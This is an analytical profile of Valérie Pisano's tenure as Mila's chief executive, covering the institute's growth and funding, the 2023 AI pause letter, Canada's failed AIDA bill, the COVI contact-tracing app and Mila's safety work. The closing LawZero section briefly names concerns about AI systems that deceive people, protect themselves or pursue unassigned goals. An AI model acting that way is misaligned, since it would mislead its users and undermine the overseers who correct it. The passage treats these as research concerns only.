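# Valérie Pisano as president and CEO of Mila, and her positions on responsible AI

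## Pisano's role and Mila's growth since 2018

Valérie Pisano is a Canadian executive who has run Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute in Montreal, as president and chief executive since May 2018. Mila is a non-profit research institute that specialises in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, founded it. Pisano trained as an economist and has made her career in management. She has publicly argued that governments should regulate AI quickly, that a research institute can build responsibility and safety into its own work, and that Canada should develop AI itself, through its companies and with allied countries. She does not necessarily share Bengio's well-known views on the dangers of AI or the positions Mila takes as an institution, though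 people often conflate the three.

### Career and appointment

Pisano earned a master's degree in applied economics at HEC Montréal and worked as a consultant at McKinsey & Company. In 2014 she co-founded the Mobïus Bias Project, which promotes discussion of women's leadership in business. From 2016 she was chief talent officer at Cirque du Soleil, responsible for 3,500 employees and artists. Mila (2018) announced her appointment on 3 May 2018, and she started on 21 May.

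That list includes no computer science, and neither of the two men who announced the appointment claimed otherwise. Pierre Boivin, who chairs Mila's board and runs the investment firm Claridge, said Mila had to drive "the rise of artificial intelligence and economic development in Quebec", and that its mission now included training, technology transfer and social dialogue as well as research. Bengio, who remained in charge of the science as scientific director, said her experience would help Mila grow both as a research organisation and as a catalyst for industry.

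The press release's reasons for hiring Pisano fit Mila's situation. According to Mila's *Annual Report* (2020) on the year 2018-19, the institute had nine professors and 140 students in early 2018. Its revenue for its first 255 days of existence was about $243,000 (all sums here are in Canadian dollars). Mila planned to put the AI researchers of four universities under one roof, rent space to companies, set up an applied research team and help students start businesses, which mostly involved leases, contracts and recruitment.

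Pisano described the job in similar terms soon after she took it, in an interview with Quebec's public pension fund manager, La Caisse's *Mila*. She had spent 15 years, she said, helping people through complex and fast-changing situations. One of her challenges would be to keep everyone working towards the same goals even where their perspectives differed. (It was a friendly interview: the head of La Caisse sat on Mila's board.)

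### How Mila is set up

Mila in its present form came out of a March 2017 decision by the Canadian government to have CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, coordinate a Pan-Canadian AI Strategy and establish three centres of excellence. These national AI institutes are Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. The strategy also funds the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, research chairs that the institutes use to recruit and keep scientists. Université de Montréal and McGill University incorporated Mila as a non-profit in July 2017, with the participation of Polytechnique Montréal and HEC Montréal.

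Mila's professors are "core" or "associate" members who hold their posts at these and other universities or, in some cases, work at companies such as Google and Microsoft. Its students also get their degrees from the universities. Mila's chief executive therefore has much less direct authority over the researchers than the head of a company laboratory would, and a rise in the number of professors does not always mean that Mila has brought someone new to Montreal.

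The first board had twelve directors, six from universities and six from business and finance. Quebec's assistant deputy minister for science and innovation attended as an observer. Pisano and Bengio were on the management team but not on the board, and this was still true a year later, according to Mila's *Annual Report* (2020) on 2019-20. Boivin was still chairman in 2025.

The letters that open each annual report show the split between the two top jobs most clearly. In the 2019-20 report, Pisano wrote about partnerships, start-ups, premises and the professional staff, while Bengio wrote about new professors, research chairs and papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The split is not sharp, since Pisano had also counted the recruitment of professors among the year's successes in her letter the year before.

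Pisano has stayed in her post through a change of scientific director. Bengio announced in March 2025 that he would step down from that role and become scientific adviser, which left him more time for research on AI safety and for LawZero, the non-profit he was about to launch. Laurent Charlin, a professor at HEC Montréal, filled in from April to September. Hugo Larochelle, a former student of Bengio's who had led Google's AI research laboratory in Montreal, then became the permanent director. *Mila's Hugo Larochelle says academia can do what industry won't* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported his view that universities still have a significant part to play in advancing AI, for instance through work with ecologists and health researchers.

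### The growth figures

Mila has published figures every year, first in annual reports and then in impact reports, starting with *Impact Report 2020-21*. The figures below run to 2024-25, the year that Mila's *Leading in a New Era* covers. Mila has since released an impact report for 2025-26. A dash means there is no comparable published figure.

| Year | Professors | Students and researchers | Whole community | Partners | Revenue ($ million) |
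|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018-19 | 41 | 265 | 450 | 19 | 7.1 |
| 2019-20 | 64 | 389 | nearly 700 | 42 | 17.0 |
| 2020-21 | 87 | about 700, plus 130 professional students | nearly 1,000 | 84 | 22.9 |
| 2021-22 | 101 | over 1,000, with professional students | – | 105 | 31.1 |
| 2022-23 | 124 | – | over 1,400 | 119 | – |
| 2023-24 | 159 | 1,154 | over 1,550 | 145 | 55.3 |
| 2024-25 | 197 | 1,222 | – | 176 | 57.2 |

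The professors' column is the most consistent, but even its starting point is uncertain. Mila reported that its faculty grew from nine to 41 in its first year, but only 15 of the 41 were senior academic members, while 18 were associates and eight worked in industry. If the original nine were all core full-time academics, which seems likely, the comparable rise was from nine to 15. The next year Mila added 23 professors, 17 of them associates. They included full professors at Université Laval and the chair of a McGill engineering department, who presumably already had their university jobs.

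The student figures are even harder to compare. Mila published totals of 179 and 248 for 2018-19, and a year later gave 265 for the same year. That last figure is the first report's 306 "researchers" minus the 41 professors, so it includes visitors and applied research staff. The 700 for 2020-21 includes interns and visitors. The figure in Mila's *Impact Report 2021-22* adds students on professional master's and diploma courses, whom Mila had listed separately the year before. Only the last two rows, which both count "student researchers", are safely comparable, and they differ by 6%.

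"Community" has also meant several things. In a 2021 Mila statement, Bengio put the community at nearly 1,000, counting staff and partners. Mila's figure of 1,400 for 2022-23 includes employees. Mila's *Impact Report 2023-2024* gives "over 1,300 researchers" in its foreword and more than 1,550 members further down. The smaller number is evidently the sum of 159 professors and 1,154 student researchers, which is 1,313.

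Mila called its partners "industry partners" up to 2022-23 and has since also used the broader "partner organizations". The partner count is net of departures, which have become noticeable. Mila welcomed 49 new partners in 2024-25 but its total rose by only 31, so about 18 must have left. The revenue figures are for years ending 31 March, while many of the headcounts date from the following September or October. The 2024-25 revenue figure excludes LawZero, on which Mila spent a further $2.6 million.

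Pisano's official biography, Mila's *Valérie Pisano*, puts Mila's community at close to 2,000 "researchers and professionals" and describes its growth since 2018 as exponential. That description is fair for the number of professors, even in the strict sense, since it grew at a compound rate of about 25% a year from 2019-20 to 2024-25. It fits revenue less well, because revenue rose eightfold from 2018-19 to 2024-25 but only 3% in the last of those years.

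### Who pays

Governments provide most of Mila's revenue. Grants supplied 84% of it in 2018-19, when corporate sponsorships brought in less than $200,000. A year later, sponsorships had reached $2.3 million and the share from grants had fallen to 66%. It has not fallen much since. The two largest slices of the revenue chart in Mila's *2024-25 Impact Report* are 62.5% and 22.5%. Judging by the earlier accounts, these are almost certainly government grants and industry contracts, respectively, which would make them worth roughly $36 million and $13 million.

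Quebec was initially Mila's largest government funder. When Mila opened its building in January 2019, Mann (2019) reported in *Quebec AI institute Mila opens giant new facility in Montreal* that it would receive $80 million over five years from the province and $44 million from CIFAR under the federal strategy. Quebec's share was close to two thirds of the combined amount.

Later funding is harder to add up because governments tend to announce the size of a programme rather than each institute's share. In 2022, Ottawa put more than $443 million into the second phase of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy for the whole country. The same year, Quebec promised more than $217 million over five years for AI research and innovation, including $125 million for areas that mattered to Mila. Quebec awarded Mila itself $21 million over three years under that plan in April 2023. The Government of Canada's *Grants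 and Contributions* register also lists a federal contribution to Mila for an AI research computing cluster, running from 2025-26 to 2028-29.

Quebec's most recent grant to Mila is $36 million, which Mila (2026) announced on 27 February 2026. It is for university research in AI and for training and attracting talent, and Mila also expects it to support the use of AI in business. The economy minister, Jean Boulet, spoke of creating wealth, staying competitive and developing AI in "an ethical and responsible manner". The announcement gives neither a period nor any formal conditions. Over three years, the grant would be $12 million a year, well above the $7 million a year of the 2023 award. Over five years, it would be about the same as the 2023 rate. The full $36 million is roughly what Mila now seems to receive from all governments in a single year.

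Governments provide most of Mila's budget and companies provide much of the rest, so when Pisano asks governments to act on AI, she is addressing her main funders. This does not make her insincere, but she is an interested party, particularly on public spending.

### How much of the growth is hers

The money and the plan for Mila's expansion were in place before Pisano arrived in 2018. Ottawa had chosen Mila as a national institute in 2017, and Quebec had set aside $100 million over five years for an AI cluster in its 2017-18 budget. Since May 2017, Boivin had co-chaired the committee that designed the province's strategy. Any competent chief executive arriving in 2018 would have overseen a large expansion.

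Bengio's reputation also contributed to Mila's growth. Pisano told La Caisse that his worldwide reputation "allows us to attract and retain talent" and that he had brought so many AI specialists to Montreal. Ten months after she started, he shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, which gave Mila a recruiting advantage that management could not have created.

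The surge of interest in AI that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022 explains only part of Mila's growth. Mila had already gone from 19 partners to 105 by then. The number of organisations signing agreements with Mila did rise with the surge, from 38 in 2021-22 to 80 in 2022-23. But Montreal was attracting AI money well before ChatGPT. Mila counted more than 30 international technology companies that had opened a laboratory or office in the city between 2018 and 2021, and these were natural customers for an institute full of machine learning students.

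Vector and Amii had the same federal programme behind them, so comparing Mila's research chairs with theirs is a rough way to separate its own performance from general growth. Mila reported having 20 of the 46 Canada CIFAR AI Chairs in 2018-19, or 43%. By October 2021 it had 48, or 44% of the total. Its number of chairs more than doubled but its share hardly changed, which looks like growth in the programme rather than a gain on the other two institutes. This is weak evidence, since CIFAR may well aim for a rough balance between the three cities, and the choice of chairs has more to do with the scientific director than with the chief executive.

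The strongest evidence for Pisano's contribution is in the parts of Mila that did not exist when she arrived and were plainly her responsibility. Researchers from the four universities moved into a shared 90,000-square-foot space in January 2019, eight months after her first day. The number of corporate partnerships doubled or slightly more than doubled in each of the next two years, and sponsorship income grew twelvefold in the first. Reputation and public money made those deals easier to sign, but someone still had to build the team that signed them. Mila writes in her biography that the growth came "under her leadership". The growth did happen during her tenure, and her leadership probably caused it in the organisation and its ties with industry, but much less so among the scientists.

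Bengio's change of role in 2025 might eventually settle some of this, because it removes one of the rival explanations. The figures up to 2024-25 are too early to help, and the count of 1,222 student researchers dates from October 2025, only a month after Larochelle arrived. Bengio also remains Mila's scientific adviser.

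## The call to slow AI down and regulate it quickly

Pisano made her clearest public statement on AI policy in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. She said in The New York Times' *Canada Needs to Hurry on A.I. Oversight, Experts Warn* (2023) that AI was coming "into our lives much, much faster than anything we've seen before", while regulation lagged too far behind. She said this gap "is creating a disequilibrium that is really worrisome." She wanted Ottawa to move quickly on Bill C-27, its pending privacy and AI bill, and thought the government could act immediately in some areas, for instance by requiring labels on AI-generated text, images and voices. Her concerns included disinformation during elections and disruption in the job market.

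In the spring of 2023, Pisano supported narrowing the gap between AI and the law both by slowing the technology down and by regulating it sooner. Her name appeared in March on an open letter asking AI labs to pause, and by May she was among those pressing Parliament to act.

Her most concrete proposal was to label AI output. The problem was real, since a fake picture of a fire near the Pentagon had sent share prices down that same week. But people who set out to deceive won't label their own fakes, so a rule would have to require the companies that make the tools to build the label into the output. Even then, a determined user could use a tool from outside Canada. Labels also wouldn't help people who lost their jobs to AI.

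### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in late March 2023. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be public, verifiable and joined by all the key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue.

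The letter also listed requests for policymakers, including dedicated AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research. Another request, watermarking to distinguish real from synthetic content, is close to Pisano's idea of labels.

EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training* reprinted the letter and listed "Valerie Pisano, President & CEO, MILA" among its signatories. In the letter's first days a listing was not proof of signing, because some people had added false names. Patriquin (2023), in *Yoshua Bengio signs open letter calling for a six-month halt*, reported that the names of Bill Gates and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had since disappeared. Pisano's signature is almost certainly genuine, though. She confirmed to Patriquin that Bengio had knowingly signed, so she knew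 about the letter and could easily have had a false entry removed.

Pisano signed the letter but may not have agreed with every line. Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote it in consultation with Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign, and not all of them agreed with everything in it. One question in the letter was whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", while Pisano's examples in May were the much more ordinary worries of elections and jobs. She also took part in the Conference Board of Canada podcast *Valérie Pisano on the Rise of AI and ChatGPT*, which covered why AI leaders wanted a pause and what the technology would mean for workers.

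Critics accused the letter's backers of feeding the hype about AI and neglecting the harm it was already doing. The institute replied that it might be wrong about how soon human-level AI would arrive, but that the consequences would be profound if it was right. It added that it had also supported rules on present harms. Critics also complained that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The institute reasonably answered that researchers commonly use the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold.

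Its answer on competition was less convincing. It said that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but also admitted that the governance measures it wanted would take longer than that. A pause short enough not to set the leading labs back would probably have been too short to put those measures in place. The better argument for a pause was that it might build political will and show that rival labs could coordinate at all.

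The letter has gathered 31,810 signatures, but no leading lab paused in response. The institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, with over 134,000 signatures, goes further and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support.

The pause letter's most direct use in Canada was to support a bill already before Parliament, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which would not have paused AI development. François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, shared news of the letter on Twitter and called on MPs to move forward with the bill.

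### What AIDA would have done

Champagne had tabled AIDA in June 2022 as one part of Bill C-27, whose other parts would have replaced Canada's two-decade-old privacy law for businesses. AIDA would have applied to companies that developed AI systems or made them available in trade between provinces or across borders, but not to federal government institutions.

Under the bill, a company first had to establish whether its system was "high-impact". If it was, the company had to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, monitor the system, keep records and be open about how it worked. According to BetaKit's *Academics, CEOs push for AI regulation*, the bill also made it a crime to use unlawfully obtained data to develop AI, or to deploy AI recklessly to cause harm or to commit fraud.

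Almost everything therefore depended on the meaning of "high-impact", which the bill left Cabinet to define later through regulations. The government expected those to take at least two years after the bill passed. In November 2023 Champagne proposed amendments that listed the high-impact classes in a schedule and added provisions on machine learning and general-purpose systems. The bill was now more definite, but some MPs worried that it covered too much. openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #108 for Industry, Science and Technology* records that Rick Perkins, a Conservative, told the Commons industry committee about a company in his constituency that was training AI to distinguish scallops from surf clams, and asked whether the bill went too far.

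An AI and data commissioner would enforce the law. Catherine Régis, a Université de Montréal law professor affiliated with Mila, told the same meeting that the commissioner was still too closely tied to the innovation department after the amendments. She wanted an independent office that could impose fines. The 2024 federal budget set aside $5.1 million for the commissioner, an eighth of what the privacy commissioner's office receives.

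The bill also may not have covered election disinformation, the first danger Pisano named in 2023. Ignacio Cofone, who held a research chair in AI law at McGill, pointed out that AIDA recognised physical, psychological, property and economic harms but not harms to groups, such as damage to democracy from misinformation. A company whose system spread election disinformation could have argued that the damage fell outside the bill's definition of harm.

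### Mila's letter in support of the bill

On 18 April 2023 a group of researchers and technology executives published an open letter, which Mila had circulated, asking MPs to "strongly and urgently support" AIDA. The signatories called the bill "directionally sound" and said it balanced the protection of Canadians with "the imperative for innovation". They listed discrimination, misinformation, harm to children's mental health and disruption to the labour market among the risks of AI.

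The signatories mainly argued that if the parties did not adopt AIDA before the summer, Canada would face long delays while the technology advanced quickly. They saw an advantage in leaving the details to regulations, which the government could update as AI changed. They also argued that clear rules would help Canadian companies meet the requirements coming in Europe, Britain and the United States, and that an early law would attract customers looking for trustworthy AI.

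The wording of the call varied between sources. Tech Newsday's *Canadian experts urge Parliament to pass AI law fast* (2023) quotes a demand to "adopt" AIDA before the summer, while in BetaKit's version the demand is for the parties to "move AIDA forward" by then. *Why the Government Should Hit the Regenerate Button on Its AI Bill* (2023), by the University of Ottawa law professor Michael Geist, quotes a statement that amendments "can and will take place" in committee. The difference between adopting the bill and moving it forward matters because adoption by summer would have left about two months for a study that had not yet begun.

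Sources also differ on the number of signatories. Hemmadi (2023), in *Startup executives and researchers sign letter backing Ottawa's proposed AI law*, counted 78 at the time of publication, while BetaKit reported 76 and Tech Newsday 75. The signatories included Bengio, professors in Alberta and Quebec, partners at the law firm BLG and the heads of several technology companies.

Hemmadi also obtained an email in which a Mila executive, whom he did not name, asked people to sign the letter. The executive wrote that Minister Champagne was concerned and "has solicited the support of [the] Council on Bill C-27", meaning his AI advisory council, which Bengio co-chaired. Champagne had called an "emergency meeting" of the council in Montreal four days before the letter came out. The executive blamed the opposition's procedural tactics for delaying the bill and warned that it might slip to 2024.

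This makes the letter look less like a spontaneous appeal from scientists and more like help for a minister who needed allies. The federal government also helps fund Mila, which adds to that impression. But the email is not evidence that the signatories were insincere. Bengio, for one, had been warning about AI for weeks.

According to the email, the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, then chief scientific adviser at the Vector Institute, and the chief executives of National Bank, Cirque du Soleil, Claridge and other large companies. Cirque du Soleil was Pisano's previous employer, and Claridge was the firm of Mila's chairman. None of these signatories was on the published list. A spokesman for Mila said that Hinton had withdrawn and that the organisers had chosen a short list of people from the AI field. Hemmadi did not report why Hinton withdrew. Hinton left Google within weeks so that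 he could speak more freely about the risks of AI, so his withdrawal does not necessarily mean that he had become less supportive of regulation.

Pisano's signature is unconfirmed. None of the three outlets named her, but they named only a few signatories. She clearly supported the aim, since five weeks later The New York Times listed her among those asking for more oversight through Bill C-27.

### The case against the bill

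The minister had sought the advisory council's support, but one member, University of Ottawa law professor Teresa Scassa, declined to give hers. She agreed that Canada urgently needed to regulate AI but doubted that this was the right bill. The government had written it without consulting the public, which was a poor way to build trust. It had also given enforcement to "the same minister who's responsible for supporting and encouraging AI innovation", who would have to decide whether to penalise companies he was also supposed to help succeed.

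Scassa also rejected the argument about speed. She told Hemmadi that there was no prize for being first and that the process of making regulations was "not particularly agile". In her view, Parliament was signing a "blank cheque". Geist reached a similar conclusion and wanted the government to start again.

Civil-society groups had been campaigning against the bill since before Mila's letter, and in March 2023 some of them urged opposition leaders to vote it down. A year later, 24 organisations and 34 individuals asked Champagne to separate AIDA from the privacy bill, withdraw it, consult properly and bring back a better version. Their *Joint call for AIDA to be sent back for meaningful public consultation* (2024), published by the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG), a Canadian coalition, cited the Assembly of First Nations' objection that Ottawa had held no nation-to-nation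 consultation. The signatories included Luke Stark, an AI ethics researcher who had appeared alongside Pisano in the New York Times article. In ICLMG's *Key stakeholders call for withdrawal of controversial AI legislation* (2024), Matt Hatfield of the digital-rights group OpenMedia said the government should regulate AI "right, not first".

Companies objected to the same gaps in the bill for different reasons. Executives at AI start-ups and at large firms that used AI said they could not plan around a law that did not specify which systems it covered, and that the uncertainty could hold back innovation and adoption. Digital-rights groups thought the bill was too narrow. The government may have left the gaps partly because filling them would have pleased one side at the expense of the other.

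Bengio gave the critics their most direct reply when he appeared before the industry committee in February 2024. He said nobody knew when the next disruptive advances would come, so an imperfect law that the government could adapt later was "better than no law and better than postponing a law too much". But he conceded much of the critics' point, noting that enforcement would be about two years away under the bill's approach. He therefore wanted some duties to apply from the first day, beginning with a register in which developers of the most capable systems would report their safety measures. He also asked that national security risks count as high-impact and that safety requirements apply before a system was fully trained.

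Bengio's case for speed is strong with those additions but much weaker without them, because a framework passed quickly protects no one until the regulations exist. The November 2023 amendments also count against Mila's letter, since Champagne himself proposed to rewrite much of the bill only seven months after the signatories had asked Parliament to pass it by summer.

### What happened to the bill and what replaced it

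AIDA lapsed in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament, which ended all unfinished bills. Evan Solomon, the AI minister in the next government, promised not to bring it back (Osman, 2026, *Solomon says new laws will address Canada's AI trust deficit*). A voluntary code with similar provisions remains, and about 46 firms have signed it, including Cohere, IBM and OpenText.

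The letter's organisers feared that the bill would slip to 2024, but Canada ended up with no such law, and the critics who wanted a better AIDA did not get one either. Even if the bill had passed in mid-2023, it would have had no working regulations until about mid-2025. By then a government that did not want AIDA was in office, and it could have left the regulations unwritten.

Ottawa has taken a piecemeal approach since then. By June 2026 it had tabled four bills: one on social media and AI chatbots, one on privacy, one banning deepfakes in elections and one making it a crime to share sexualised deepfakes without consent. The two deepfake bills come closest to addressing the concern behind Pisano's labels, but they prohibit certain fakes instead of requiring labels on all AI content. AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-36* (2026) notes that the privacy bill, C-36, continues the privacy half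 of C-27 and leaves out AIDA.

The bill that deals most directly with AI companies is C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. It would require the companies behind major chatbots to act "responsibly", reduce the risk of harmful content and have protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step but said its effect would depend on the details.

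Many of those details are missing, as they were in AIDA. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) complains that the government has left dozens of key issues to future regulations. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), the bill was still before the Commons heritage committee on 5 December 2026, with one day of public testimony left and amendments to follow in the new year. The Liberals have a majority, so it will probably pass. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a University of Ottawa law professor, told Osman that the new regulator would take at least 18 months to set up after that. If the bill became law in the spring of 2027, enforcement would start in late 2028 at the earliest, more than five years after Pisano said regulation was too far behind.

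Even then, C-34 would cover chatbots and social media, not AI in general. It would leave out much of what AIDA aimed at, such as biased systems, and nearly everything in the pause letter. Martin-Bariteau said in June that Ottawa had yet to explain how it would regulate AI tools themselves. Solomon said in September that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*, 2026). CAISI, the federal safety institute, studies the risks, but neither its research nor that advocacy puts a legal duty on developers.

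Pisano seems to have said little in public since the start of 2024 about AIDA's failure, the bills that followed or extreme risks from AI, though she may have discussed them at events that the press did not cover. In *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026), Mila "enthusiastically" welcomed AI for All, the national strategy of June 2026, but it was responding to one of its main funders. The statement does not show whether Pisano still supports a pause or would still want a law like AIDA.

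## Responsible AI and safety work at Mila

Mila started work on responsible AI without waiting for a law. It trains officials, advises companies and builds tools, on the view that a research institute can make AI safer through what it chooses to build and teach. Pisano made a version of this argument in ROOST's *Strengthening the Global Safety Commons* (2026), which announced a partnership between Mila and ROOST, a non-profit that distributes open-source safety tools. She said AI safety "should not be left to a handful of large companies" that make their trade-offs in private.

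An academic institute has no chatbot to sell, so it can work on problems that companies have little reason to fix, and it can give away the results, though nobody has to use them.

### Principles, courses and projects

The Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, published in December 2018, is the best-known statement of responsible AI principles from Montreal. It was a Université de Montréal project, not a Mila one. A group led by the philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac, with Bengio among its members, consulted the public and then drafted ten principles on subjects including privacy, equity and democratic participation. Organisations sign up voluntarily. In 2023 Mila and UNESCO published *Missing Links in AI Governance*, a collection of essays on questions that policymakers had neglected.

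Mila counted 9,677 learners in its responsible-AI programmes and conferences in 2024-25. It has also worked with CIFAR to advise more than 20 public and civil-society organisations on AI policy since 2024. Its AI Policy Fellowship, which began in August 2025, pairs 13 people from universities, industry, government and civil society with Mila researchers for six months.

Mila's applied projects include Biasly, which works on detecting misogyny in text, and First Languages AI Reality, which develops speech recognition for Indigenous languages. Mila has also been developing Allia with a group of companies since February 2025. Allia is an AI agent that helps families of autistic children apply for financial aid, because many applications fail for lack of information. Families and support workers were trying it out by the end of 2025, but Mila had not yet reported whether it led to more approved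 applications.

OpenFake is a large dataset of real and AI-generated political images for training and testing deepfake detectors. Its developers found that detectors trained on it did significantly better than those trained on older datasets, which contain fakes from outdated generators. Such detectors partly make up for the weakness in Pisano's 2023 labelling proposal because they can catch fakes whose makers never labelled them. The dataset needs constant updating as generators improve.

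Mila's Responsible AI Advisory reviews other organisations' products for possible harms and suggests remedies. Its clients include the city of Vaudreuil-Dorion, which wanted a chatbot to answer residents' questions. The quality of such reviews is limited by the available measures, and Mila's own researchers have found shortcomings in those. Shalaleh Rismani and three colleagues at Mila and McGill examined nearly 800 measures of AI's social and ethical effects. Most covered fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, and were applied to the model or its output. Few covered how a system might end up harming someone.

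### COVI, the contact-tracing app

COVI, Mila's COVID-19 app, is the most revealing case because Mila tried to build responsibility into a product for a whole country and explained its choices in public. The institute put together a team of 50 to develop the app shortly after social distancing began in March 2020. *COVI White Paper* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2020) set out the design that May. Pisano is one of the paper's 25 authors but not one of the six contacts for parts of the project, so she presumably did more to run the project than to design the app.

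Most contact-tracing apps were binary. When a user tested positive, the app warned people whose phones had recently been near that user's. COVI would have estimated a risk for every user, tested or not. A machine learning model on each phone would have combined the owner's age, sex, health conditions, symptoms and habits with the risk levels of people detected nearby over Bluetooth. It would have estimated how contagious the owner had been on each of the past 14 days, on a 16-level scale.

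Suppose Bob met Alice on Tuesday and fell ill on Friday. His phone might calculate that he had probably been contagious on Tuesday and send Alice's phone a higher risk level for that day. Her phone would recalculate her own risk and might display advice to stay at home before she had any symptoms. The phones would show Bob and Alice only advice, not risk scores.

The evidence that COVI's method would work came from a simulation of 1,000 people, 60% of whom used the app. With the total number of contacts held equal, the method cut the spread of the virus more than binary tracing, which did better than uniform social distancing. But the team had trained the model on data from the same simulator, and the simulated users changed their behaviour as the app advised, which real people might not have done.

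#### What would leave the phone

The app would send encrypted risk levels to a user's contacts through a chain of servers that shuffled the messages to hide who sent them. It would also report basic usage, such as whether someone had finished setup. Health details would leave the phone only if the user volunteered them for research. A volunteer's phone would send a packet about once a day, under a random identifier, containing the user's age band, sex, health conditions, symptoms, any confirmed diagnosis, details of contacts and the types of places visited. It would send rough location separately, by postal zones with a median of about 20,000 residents. Individual records would expire within 90 days, and governments would receive only aggregate data.

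Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that these protections had limits. They compared the volunteered data to clinical trial records and said that its main protection was legal, not technical. They also described how a hotel with 1,000 rooms could use ten phones to learn which guests later tested positive. Staff would switch on a different combination of phones outside each room. Ten phones allow 1,024 combinations, enough to give each room its own, so the set of phones that later received a warning would identify the guest. Any app of this kind has this weakness, but the team acknowledged that COVI's graded messages added further risks.

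A new non-profit, COVI Canada, would hold the volunteered data and oversee the app, with advice from experts in health, ethics and human rights. It would close when the pandemic ended. It promised never to sell the data or let anyone use it for surveillance or to enforce quarantine. Mila's *Louise Arbour and Louise Otis to head COVI Canada* (2020) named Arbour, a former Supreme Court judge, as honorary president and Otis, a former Quebec appeal judge, as chair of the board. They were credible choices, but Mila announced them on 26 May, several days after giving the federal government a test version of the app. They could have supervised how the app ran but probably had little say in its design.

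#### Ottawa's refusal and the critics

The federal government rejected COVI within days. Patriquin (2020) reported the decision on 4 June in *Federal government rules out adoption of Mila Institute’s COVID-19 contact-tracing app*. An unnamed source told him that the government was uneasy about how much data the app would collect and that several provinces preferred simpler technology from Apple and Google. The worry about data was partly misplaced, since medical details would stay on the phone by default. But users would have had to trust that they did, while a simpler app could work without their medical history.

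A fuller critique came five days later from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020), a non-profit unconnected with Mila despite the similar field and city. It praised the breadth of Mila's risk analysis but found important gaps:

- Mila had not released the code or the simulated data, so outsiders could not check its claims.
- It had not tested whether users would follow the app's advice.
- It had not named the civil-society groups it said it had consulted.
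- It had not made clear who would be liable if the app failed, or whether the overseers would be fully separate from the developers.

The institute's criticism of the timing was less persuasive. It objected that next-day warnings could help people in sparsely populated areas work out who had infected them, and that waiting a day put others at risk. Mila could not have fixed both problems, because the delay was meant to protect privacy.

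Mila's main defence was already in the white paper, where Bengio and colleagues argued that the country had to take any significant chance of the app being widely adopted, because the difference between a reproduction number of 1.5 and one of 0.9 was so large. Starting from 100 cases, the tenth round of infection would produce about 5,800 new cases at 1.5 and about 35 at 0.9. But other apps were possible. By the team's own account, about half the population had to take part, so a less accurate app that more people trusted could have done more good than COVI.

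Pisano accepted the decision, telling Patriquin, "The government has chosen another technology and we're okay with that." A week later she co-signed Bengio's *Science and innovation in times of a pandemic*, which called the concerns of citizens and experts legitimate and said the project had started a useful debate. It did not answer the technical objections. In July the team confirmed that it would not release COVI to the public, to avoid splitting users between apps. It planned to publish the code for researchers and other governments. Ottawa launched its own app, COVID Alert, on 31 July, according to the Government of Canada's *Evaluation of the National COVID-19 Exposure Notification App*.

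COVI only partly supports Pisano's position. Mila disclosed risks that a company might have hidden, worked with the federal privacy commissioner and asked for more consent than the law required. It also said that COVI adhered to the Montreal Declaration, but this was its own assessment. A government that could reject COVI decided whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

### The move towards AI safety

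Since 2024, Mila has labelled more of its work as safety. On 12 November 2024, it hosted the launch of CAISI, the federal AI safety institute. In a statement, Pisano called the launch "a key step toward fostering greater understanding and trust in AI systems" (Mila, 2024). At the same event, Bengio asked for strong safety guarantees for advanced models, which is a more demanding goal than trust because people can trust a system that isn't safe.

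CAISI's initial budget was $50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). That is $10 million a year, less than a fifth of Mila's revenue. The budget pays for research that CIFAR manages and for government projects at the National Research Council. Mila described CAISI as backed by a $2.4 billion investment, but that figure was for the whole federal AI package.

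#### LawZero

LawZero works on the dangers that most concern Bengio: AI systems that deceive people, protect themselves or pursue goals nobody gave them. He launched it in June 2025 with about US$30 million in donations, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). To address these dangers, LawZero is developing "Scientist AI", a system meant to understand the world and give truthful answers instead of acting on its own. Mila, which incubated LawZero and remains its operating partner, has called Scientist AI a practical, effective and secure alternative to today's AI agents. That claim was premature because the system is still in development.

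Pisano is a member of LawZero's board, not its staff. LawZero (2026) announced on 15 January 2026 that it had appointed her, Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and three others. The board oversees the organisation's strategy, and its priorities for the year included fundraising and access to computing power. Her membership shows that she supports the project, but not how likely she thinks Bengio's worst cases are. It also gives her a role on both sides of LawZero's relationship with Mila. LawZero chose to be a non-profit to insulate itself from market and government pressures, to which Mila is more exposed.

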